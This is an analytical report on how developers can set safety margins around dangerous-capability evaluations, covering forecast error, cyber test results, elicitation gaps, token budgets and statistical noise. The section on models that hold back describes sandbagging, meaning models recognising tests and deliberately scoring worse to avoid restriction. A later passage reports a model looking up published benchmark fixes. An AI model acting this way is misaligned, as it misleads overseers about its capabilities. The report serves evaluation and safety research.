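Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could make part of the earlier growth look faster than it was. It can't explain the speed of growth since March 2025, because the leading models had passed that range by then.

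A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of the length of research tasks that models complete 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict. If the danger is a model that automates AI research, a developer that relied on the trend would be warned too early and might add safeguards before it needed them. This gap is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

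Forecasts of AI cyberattack capabilities have been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat the projections based on that figure. The revision raises expected growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. A developer that set its test interval based on the November estimate would have assumed a growth rate half the true one, or slightly more.

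The measured pace also depends on how much computation testers allow. AISI's February estimate was for runs capped at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). AISI later found that raising such caps changes both how capable the leading models look and how fast they appear to improve. Two developers who test the same models with different caps could therefore get different growth rates for the margin formula.

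### A test that lasted one generation

After Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built harder simulated networks. The hardest was Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did.

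OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the cyber test Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two newer models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on the test, said that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

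The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so these favourable conditions are not a good explanation for the difference between the models.

A developer that used Zero Energy as its danger threshold and counted only complete successes would have had no warning, because the score would have gone from zero for one model to 100% for the next. Testing more often could have helped only if the developer had also tested GPT-6 Astra partway through training.

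Other tests of the same two models show a large improvement, but a less abrupt one. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave them sets of hacking challenges at several levels of difficulty. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* are:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Finding new flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
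| Finding new flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Finding new flaws in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying out a full attack from start to finish | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could already carry out 27% of the full attacks, so a developer with these tests would have known that the next model might do much better. This supports Schaeffer's argument, since the jump seemed sudden partly because of how AISI's test was scored. But success on the full attacks more than doubled in one generation, so a developer that expected a modest improvement would still have been badly wrong.

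The next surprise could come at the elite level, where neither model succeeded. Two scores of zero are not enough to predict whether the next model will solve an elite challenge or whether that will take five more generations. Irregular's other levels are not much help, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels were a poor guide to how well a model would do.

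### Turning past errors into a margin

A developer can estimate its forecast error by comparing old forecasts with what happened. Those forecasts have to have been made as far ahead as the margin must cover. In the earlier worked example, with six months between tests and three months to respond, that is nine months, so the errors in one-month forecasts would be too small to use for setting the margin.

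An error in the predicted growth rate builds up steadily, so the developer can scale a past error to the period it needs to forecast. The trend of time horizons doubling every seven months fell short by 1.9 doublings over 20 months, or nearly 0.1 doublings a month. Over nine months, it would have fallen short by about 0.9 doublings.

Suppose a developer has ten forecasts made nine months ahead. On average, capability came out 0.1 doublings higher than predicted, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.36. With so few examples, the developer should use the larger multiplier that nuclear engineers use for a sample of ten, 2.91 in place of 1.645:

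allowance = average error + multiplier × standard deviation = 0.1 + 2.91 × 0.36 = 1.15 doublings

With the smaller multiplier it would be 0.7. The developer would then combine the random part with measurement noise, as in the margin formula.

Collecting forecasts over ten separate nine-month periods would take seven and a half years, and the oldest would be about models quite unlike today's. A developer can get more examples by backtesting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what followed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses backtests to choose a forecasting method, then applies it to three tests, of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The forecasts for the AI research test drew on METR's scores for eight models, which is a small number for estimating any trend. Backtests also overlap.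 The two March 2025 forecasts of time horizons share one outcome, so their errors aren't independent.

A developer can check its own estimate of forecast error against an expert's stated uncertainty. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, made almost a year ahead, gave a range of 15 to 40 hours. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. A developer whose backtests give a much smaller spread for forecasts that far ahead should check whether those backtests all come from an unusually steady period.

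Even a careful sample of past forecast errors can't include changes in trend that haven't happened yet. A developer that had backtested its forecasts on the years before 2024 would have found errors around a stable trend, which would not have prepared it for the doubling time falling from seven months to 3.6. Over nine months, that change adds 1.2 doublings of the time horizon. AISI's revision for cyberattacks, from 8 months to 4.7, adds 0.8. Allowing about one extra doubling for a change of trend therefore seems reasonable for these two measures. The developer should add it in full, because a faster trend pushes every later result in the same direction, unless the sample already includes a change of this size, in which case adding the whole amount would count it twice.

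The developer should also compare the margin with the largest gain it has seen from one model to the next. If a single new model can cross the whole margin, more frequent tests of finished models won't give any warning. This comparison requires tests with graded scores. Zero Energy alone could show that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether the difference was one doubling or five.

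## How much capability a test can fail to show

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the elicitation gap is the capability that the score doesn't show. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless the researchers say how they got the model to perform. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance.

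A test can understate a model's capability because the testers put in too little effort, for example by testing it on software flaws without giving it a debugger. It can also do so because someone later invents a technique that gets more out of the model, or because the model recognises the test and holds back. More thorough testing fixes the first problem, but it can't anticipate every later technique and may not work on a model that holds back.

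### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included exploiting flaws in small programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored an average of 5% at exploiting buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Meta's researchers concluded that models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit it, without first writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built Naptime, a scaffold (software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools). It let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit its answer to an automatic checker.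 With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% in a single attempt of up to 16 steps, and 100% with ten attempts.

Repetition alone would not have revealed this. With the original prompt, 20 attempts brought GPT-4 Turbo to only 20%.

Naptime helped much less with a second class of flaws, advanced memory corruption. Glazunov and Brand found that many of these problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and removed it. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 26% in one attempt without Naptime and 32% with it. With 20 attempts, the scores were 32% and 55%.

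Weaker models gained less from Naptime. On buffer overflows, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's single-attempt score only from 2% to 4%, because smaller models struggled to use several tools in a row. A developer that had measured the elicitation gap on GPT-3.5 Turbo and assumed the same gap for GPT-4 Turbo would have left far too small a safety margin. Small changes in instructions also mattered. Adding one sentence telling Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score over 20 attempts with Naptime from 26% to as much as 72%.

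### Measuring the gap in training compute

To set its safety margin, a developer needs to express a gain such as 66 percentage points in terms of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the technique. If a model scores 60% with a new tool, and would need five times the training compute to score 60% without it, the gain is fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. The developer can enter the number of doublings in the margin formula as the elicitation gap.

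Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers, and often could work out only the minimum gain from a technique. In one study, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the one most likely to be right. With this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved performance more than that increase in training compute would have.

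| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection among candidate programs | About 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Training a checker on each step of a solution | About 8-fold | 3 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9-fold | Over 3.2 |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10-fold | Over 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20-fold | Over 4.3 |
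| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26-fold | Over 4.7 |

Most of the techniques studied improved performance on suitable tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The fivefold gap in the earlier worked example is at the low end of this range. A twentyfold gap would widen the margin in that example from 5.5 doublings to 7.5, or from 46-fold to about 180-fold.

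The range probably overstates the gap for a model that a developer tests well today, because developers now apply many of these techniques before testing and because researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. But an attacker can combine several techniques, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how large the combined gain would be.

### Converting a score into doublings

The step-checking technique in the table shows how the conversion works. It raised a maths score by 8 points. Separately, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 72%, where the smaller model scored 52%. The extra compute was therefore worth 20 points. If each doubling adds the same number of points:

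doublings = log₂ 200 × (8 ÷ 20) = 7.6 × 0.4 ≈ 3

The same calculation fails for Naptime. With Meta's original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2% on buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If the same is true of the Turbo versions, a tenfold increase in compute added 3 points, and matching Naptime's 66-point gain would take 22 tenfold increases, which nobody could achieve. The estimate is so high because scores with that prompt were stuck near zero, where extra compute barely changes them.

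Davidson and colleagues had a similar problem when the straight-line method gave a 1.2 million-fold gain on a maths test for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting. They called some of their estimates implausibly high. The conversion is only reasonable if the developer has scores from several models without the technique, and those scores cover the range that the technique reaches. Even then, the result applies only to that kind of task, because learning to use a calculator helps a model with some tasks, while more training usually makes it better at everything.

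METR (2024) tested how fine-tuning, prompts and tools affect GPT-4's performance on 195 ordinary tasks for AI agents. GPT-4 completed about 5% of them before any fine-tuning and 30% after OpenAI's fine-tuning, a gain about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. GPT-4's success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

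If OpenAI's fine-tuning was worth a tenfold increase in compute, METR's 8 points were worth about one doubling of compute. On the maths test, 8 points were worth three doublings. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. But METR could not work with the model's weights. Companies may also have put less effort into improving dangerous skills than ordinary ones, which would leave an attacker more room to improve them. Testers can also accidentally widen the gap between what a test shows and what a model can do. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

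### Larger budgets at run time

Recent studies have found large gaps that come from how much computation testers allow for each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. (These are the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, instead of the usual 50%.)

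That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings of the time horizon. AISI had estimated, using the smaller limit, that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so a test at that limit would lag about 13 months behind what the models could do. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles 3.5 times in 13 months, more than the 2.3 doublings that the worked example allowed for the whole elicitation gap. The lag is shorter if progress has sped up since that estimate.

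A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that set a lower limit would have recorded a failure however capable its model was.

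An attacker needs little money or skill to use a larger token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, reports that AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

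Developers can therefore close much of this gap by paying for longer runs, although the cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats. In AISI's joint study, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size cost about twice as much as the last.

Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that researchers usually allow with much larger ones:

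| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
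| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench had a tiny budget and still gained almost nothing.

Feedback explains some of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, while someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait days or weeks. The run-time part of the gap may therefore be larger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, though none of these tests measured help with weapons. Within security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that extra spending helped models on a set of attack challenges but did not meaningfully improve their results on a defensive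 test.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart suggested that future models might be easier to test well, because developers would train them to act as agents and the models would rely less on special scaffolds. They called this prediction very uncertain.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Neither product lengthened the time horizon by a statistically significant amount. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat the general scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5 in 51% of samples, and Codex did so with GPT-5 in 15%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

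Some people who use these products disagree. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real work came from products like Claude Code, and that METR's measurements miss it. METR replied that it had tested both products. Both sides may be right, because people usually check on these products as they work, whereas METR leaves the model to work alone. A scaffold could help a person and a model working together without helping the model alone. To assess the risk of misuse by skilled attackers, a developer should therefore also test people and models working together.

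Participants in the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* had a similar argument. One doubted that better scaffolding could raise scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, by more than the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.5's score and Sonnet 4's.

Specialised scaffolds can still raise scores in a narrow area. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes one built to find and exploit flaws in the software of AI agents. It scored 59%, while Codex scored 38% with a smaller token limit and 46% with the same limit as the scaffold. The extra tokens therefore added 8 points and the scaffold another 13, a much smaller gain than Naptime produced in 2024.

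The run-time part of the gap seems to be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. If a developer keeps the same token limit for years, its tests may understate each new generation's capability by more than the last. A developer that raises the limit as its models improve can probably rely on a good general scaffold for most tasks, but should still build specialized scaffolds for the dangers it worries about most.

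### How companies allow for the gap

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a test because it refuses, not because it lacks the skill. An attacker might use prompts to get around the refusals, or steal the weights and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, therefore required tests on versions without such safety training. Testers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

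What counts as "realistic" depends on the attacker. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends considering an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power separately. A lone novice may try only a few prompts, while a government could build its own scaffold and run thousands of attempts. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a government, whose abilities are partly secret.

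Anthropic also left headroom for later techniques. A model passed only if it was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The headroom had to cover the months after testing, in case a customer improved the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or someone stole it. Anthropic gave no number and admitted that the effects of these enhancements were very difficult to estimate. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, tried to predict them as compute-equivalent gains but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

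OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. It says OpenAI accounts for this uncertainty and retests as techniques improve.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of these tests is to put an upper bound on capability. This is a fair objection to a policy that stops at the lower bound. If a model breaks into 15 of 100 networks and the danger threshold is 50, the developer needs to know whether better elicitation could get it into another 35. The developer can only judge this by estimating the gap and adding it to the score, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much to add. OpenAI did act on this kind of uncertainty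 with Astra.

### Hosted models and released weights

The safety margin a developer needs depends on whether it can withdraw the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest and withdraw it, so the margin has to cover new techniques only until the developer has run the next test and responded to the results.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model, build scaffolds for it and spend more on computation as prices fall. The safety margin then has to cover every resulting improvement for as long as the model could add to the danger.

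Anthropic informally estimates a threefold gain a year from work after pretraining. At that rate, a hosted model tested every six months, with three months to respond, needs headroom for nine months of improvement, or roughly 2.3-fold (1.2 doublings). A released model would need headroom for roughly 27-fold improvement (4.8 doublings) over three years, or 243-fold (7.9 doublings) over five. These margins are in addition to the gap that exists on the day of the test.

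The longer-term figures may be too high, since the easiest improvements to an old model will probably run out. Newer models may also overtake the old one, so it adds little to the danger. But a single discovery could improve the old model by more than the estimate, and the developer would have no way to respond.

OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this by suggesting that testers fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. Anthropic's 2025 policy noted that a model with public weights might never pass a test of its safeguards, because users could easily remove them. Low capability may be the only lasting protection for such a model. The same applies to a stolen model, so the headroom for a hosted model is enough only if its weights stay secure.

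### Models that hold back

A model can also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI defines it as the ability and tendency to perform very differently in tests than under real conditions, which makes the tests invalid.

Several companies have described, in the system cards they publish with new models, models that wrote in their reasoning that a task looked like a test. In some experiments, models gave worse answers after learning that a high score would lead developers to restrict them. A model may say that it is in a test and still do its best. But a model that can't tell tests from real use can't hold back only during tests, and developers lose that protection as models get better at recognising tests.

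A fixed margin may not cover this kind of gap. Suppose the warning line is 20 break-ins out of 100. One model could manage 30 but stops at 15, and its successor could manage 90 but also stops at 15. The gap has grown from 15 break-ins to 75, but the developer sees the same score of 15 however often it runs the test. A margin based on the first model's gap would be far too small for the second.

If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. One such way is to fine-tune the model on correct solutions, so that training rewards it for using the skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software flaws, where people can supply examples. They don't expect it to work for skills that people lack, such as finding a new kind of flaw, because nobody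 can write the training examples.

A developer can also look for scores that are inconsistent with each other. If a model writes excellent software but is much worse than older models at exploiting software flaws, the developer has reason to suspect that it is deliberately underperforming. This check won't catch a model that underperforms on everything, or one whose lowered scores stay close to the expected trend.

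How much a hidden skill matters depends on who could use it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, testers only need to find what human attackers could get out of the model. If the model hides a skill from everyone, attackers can't use it until someone finds a way to bring it out. But a model that acts against its developer could use a skill that no tester had found. A low score justifies weaker safeguards against that danger only if the developer has separate evidence that the model was trying on the test.

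## Random error in test scores, and tests that models outgrow

A model using its full ability can still score too low by chance. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 imitation company networks and the model breaks into 20, a score of 40%. A second run might produce 17 break-ins or 23, and a different set of 50 networks might produce 15 or 25. The safety margin has to cover these errors.

### Where the noise comes from

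Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Scores from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores still had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points when they set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

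The computers that run the test also affect the score, because AI agents install software and run programs as they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found a 6-point gap between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure trouble kept OpenAI from running 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on two of its models. Those 23 problems could have moved the full score by up to 4.6 points.

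Graders make mistakes too. If an automatic grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones, a model with a true success rate of 40% will score about 41%, which hardly matters. But a model that never succeeds will score 5%, and the developer may mistake this for the first sign of a dangerous skill.

Flawed tasks can distort scores more than flawed grading does. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test, are broken. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the published fix for 63% of the problems it solved on that test. When Cursor cut off access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Averaging repeated runs won't remove an error like this, because it is the same in every run.

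The last source of noise is the choice of tasks. METR (2026) considers this the most important uncertainty in its time horizons, and estimates that it often shifts them by a factor of two in either direction.

### The standard error of a score

If a model has probability p of success and the developer gives it n unrelated tasks, the usual size of the random error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

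A score of 40% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 points. On 500 tasks the error is 2.2 points, because ten times as many tasks divide the error by the square root of ten. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the 50-task score is consistent with a true rate from 26% to 54%. If the danger threshold is a 50% success rate, as in the earlier example, the developer can't rule out that the model has reached it. The 500-task score, with an interval of 36% to 44%, would rule that out, as long as the model showed everything it could do.

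*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing a standard error with every score. It treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. This suits a developer worried about cyberattacks, since real attackers will face networks that aren't in the test.

Running the same 50 tasks again removes only part of the error. With K runs of each task, the formula becomes:

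standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n)

More runs reduce the variance within each task, which comes from chance in the model's answers, but not the variance between tasks, which comes from having picked these 50 networks and not others. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, unlimited reruns would remove two thirds of the total variance. For a score of 50% on 50 tasks, this would cut the standard error from 7.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

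Real tasks can be more lopsided than that. METR reports that on tasks taking people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, unlimited reruns of 50 tasks would remove only a third of the variance, leaving a standard error of 5.8 points. Adding 50 new tasks and running all 100 once would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

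Related tasks make the error larger than the simple formula gives. If five of the practice networks run the same software, a model that can exploit one can probably exploit the others, so they provide less information than five unrelated networks. For groups of equal size, the corrected standard error is the simple one multiplied by √(1 + (group size − 1) × correlation). With ten groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the error on 50 tasks rises from 6.9 points to 12. Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic models on three published tests. It made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one and more than three times as large on another.

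METR's public data have both problems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in the current release, but they cover only 228 tasks from 79 families. Because of this grouping, METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

Some of this error cancels when a developer compares two models on the same tasks, because tasks that are unusually hard for one are often hard for the other. Miller recommends calculating the difference task by task. A developer can therefore measure how much capability grew between rounds more precisely than how close either model is to a dangerous level.

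### From points to doublings

To add measurement noise to the margin formula, the developer has to convert it from points into doublings of effective compute:

noise in doublings = standard error ÷ points gained per doubling

If each doubling adds 5 points to the score, the 6.9-point error on 50 tasks equals about 1.4 doublings, and the 2.2-point error on 500 tasks equals about 0.4. The 6-point difference that Anthropic found between computing set-ups would equal 1.2 doublings on such a test.

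The conversion works only in the middle of the scale. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. On a standard curve of this kind (a logistic curve) that gains 5 points per doubling at a score of 40%, a 50-task test would have these errors:

| Score | Standard error, in points | Points gained per doubling | Error in doublings |
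|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 98% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

As the score approaches 100%, the points gained per doubling shrink faster than the error in points. The developer therefore knows less and less about how capable the model is, even though the smaller error makes the test appear more precise. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 5% has the same errors as one of 95%.

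At exactly 0% or 100%, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals based on this formula, which should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which uses a slightly more complicated formula that still works at 0% and 100%. By Wilson's formula, a model that fails 50 out of 50 tasks could have a true success rate of up to 7%, and one that fails 10 out of 10 could have a rate of up to 28%. Ten failed break-in attempts are therefore weak evidence that a model can't break in.

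### METR's confidence intervals

METR calculates its intervals by resampling its data thousands of times and recalculating the time horizon each time. Each resample picks task families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. METR (2026) published the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, and Planned Obsolescence gives the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November.

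| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 13 |

Each interval covers about a year of progress. Only the part above the estimate matters for a safety margin, and that part is 2.1 doublings of the time horizon for Opus 4.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.6, or seven to nine months of growth. A developer that relied on the central estimate for Opus 4.6 could have thought it had until the end of the year to prepare for a capability the model already had.

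These intervals leave out some sources of error. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own rough correction for noisy task lengths might instead lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%.

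A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon. Without the public tasks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a time horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled down the fitted curve.

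### When models pass nearly every task

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models pass so much of it that their scores can no longer be used to tell them apart. A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one. If a model saturates a warning test, the developer has been warned but can't tell whether the model is three doublings short of the danger threshold or already past it.

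METR's tasks reached this point in 2026. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it further to the right.

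In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model with a time horizon of 20 hours and one with 60 might look the same on these tasks. If the danger threshold were 40 hours, a developer could not have used METR's tasks to tell whether a model was above or below it.

METR had already expanded its test in January so that it could measure more capable models. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which METR said made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. By the square-root rule, going from 14 independent tasks to 31 reduces the error by about a third. Within four months, the leading model had passed the range the new tasks could measure.

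### What evaluators use instead

The most direct replacement for a test that models have outgrown is a harder one. Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks for the November estimate of up to 27 hours. Paying skilled people to spend days on each task is expensive, so there tend to be few of them. Their lengths are also less certain. If an expert guesses that a task takes 40 hours and is wrong by a factor of four, the true length could be 10 hours or 160.

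In cybersecurity, the harder replacement was Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in all 12 runs. By Wilson's formula, the model's true success rate on this network is at least 76%. But all 12 runs tested the same task, so they don't measure how the model would do on a network with different defences.

METR also added open-ended tasks that people have to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both tests leave plenty of room for models to improve. But if every model fails, they all score at the bottom of the scale, and the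 developer can't tell them apart. Graded marks would help, provided different judges give similar marks.

Trials with novices measure the danger more directly, but they are imprecise unless large. Suppose 50% of the novices with a model's help and 30% of those without it complete the practice attack. With 20 people in each group, the 20-point difference has a standard error of 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the standard error is 6.8 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

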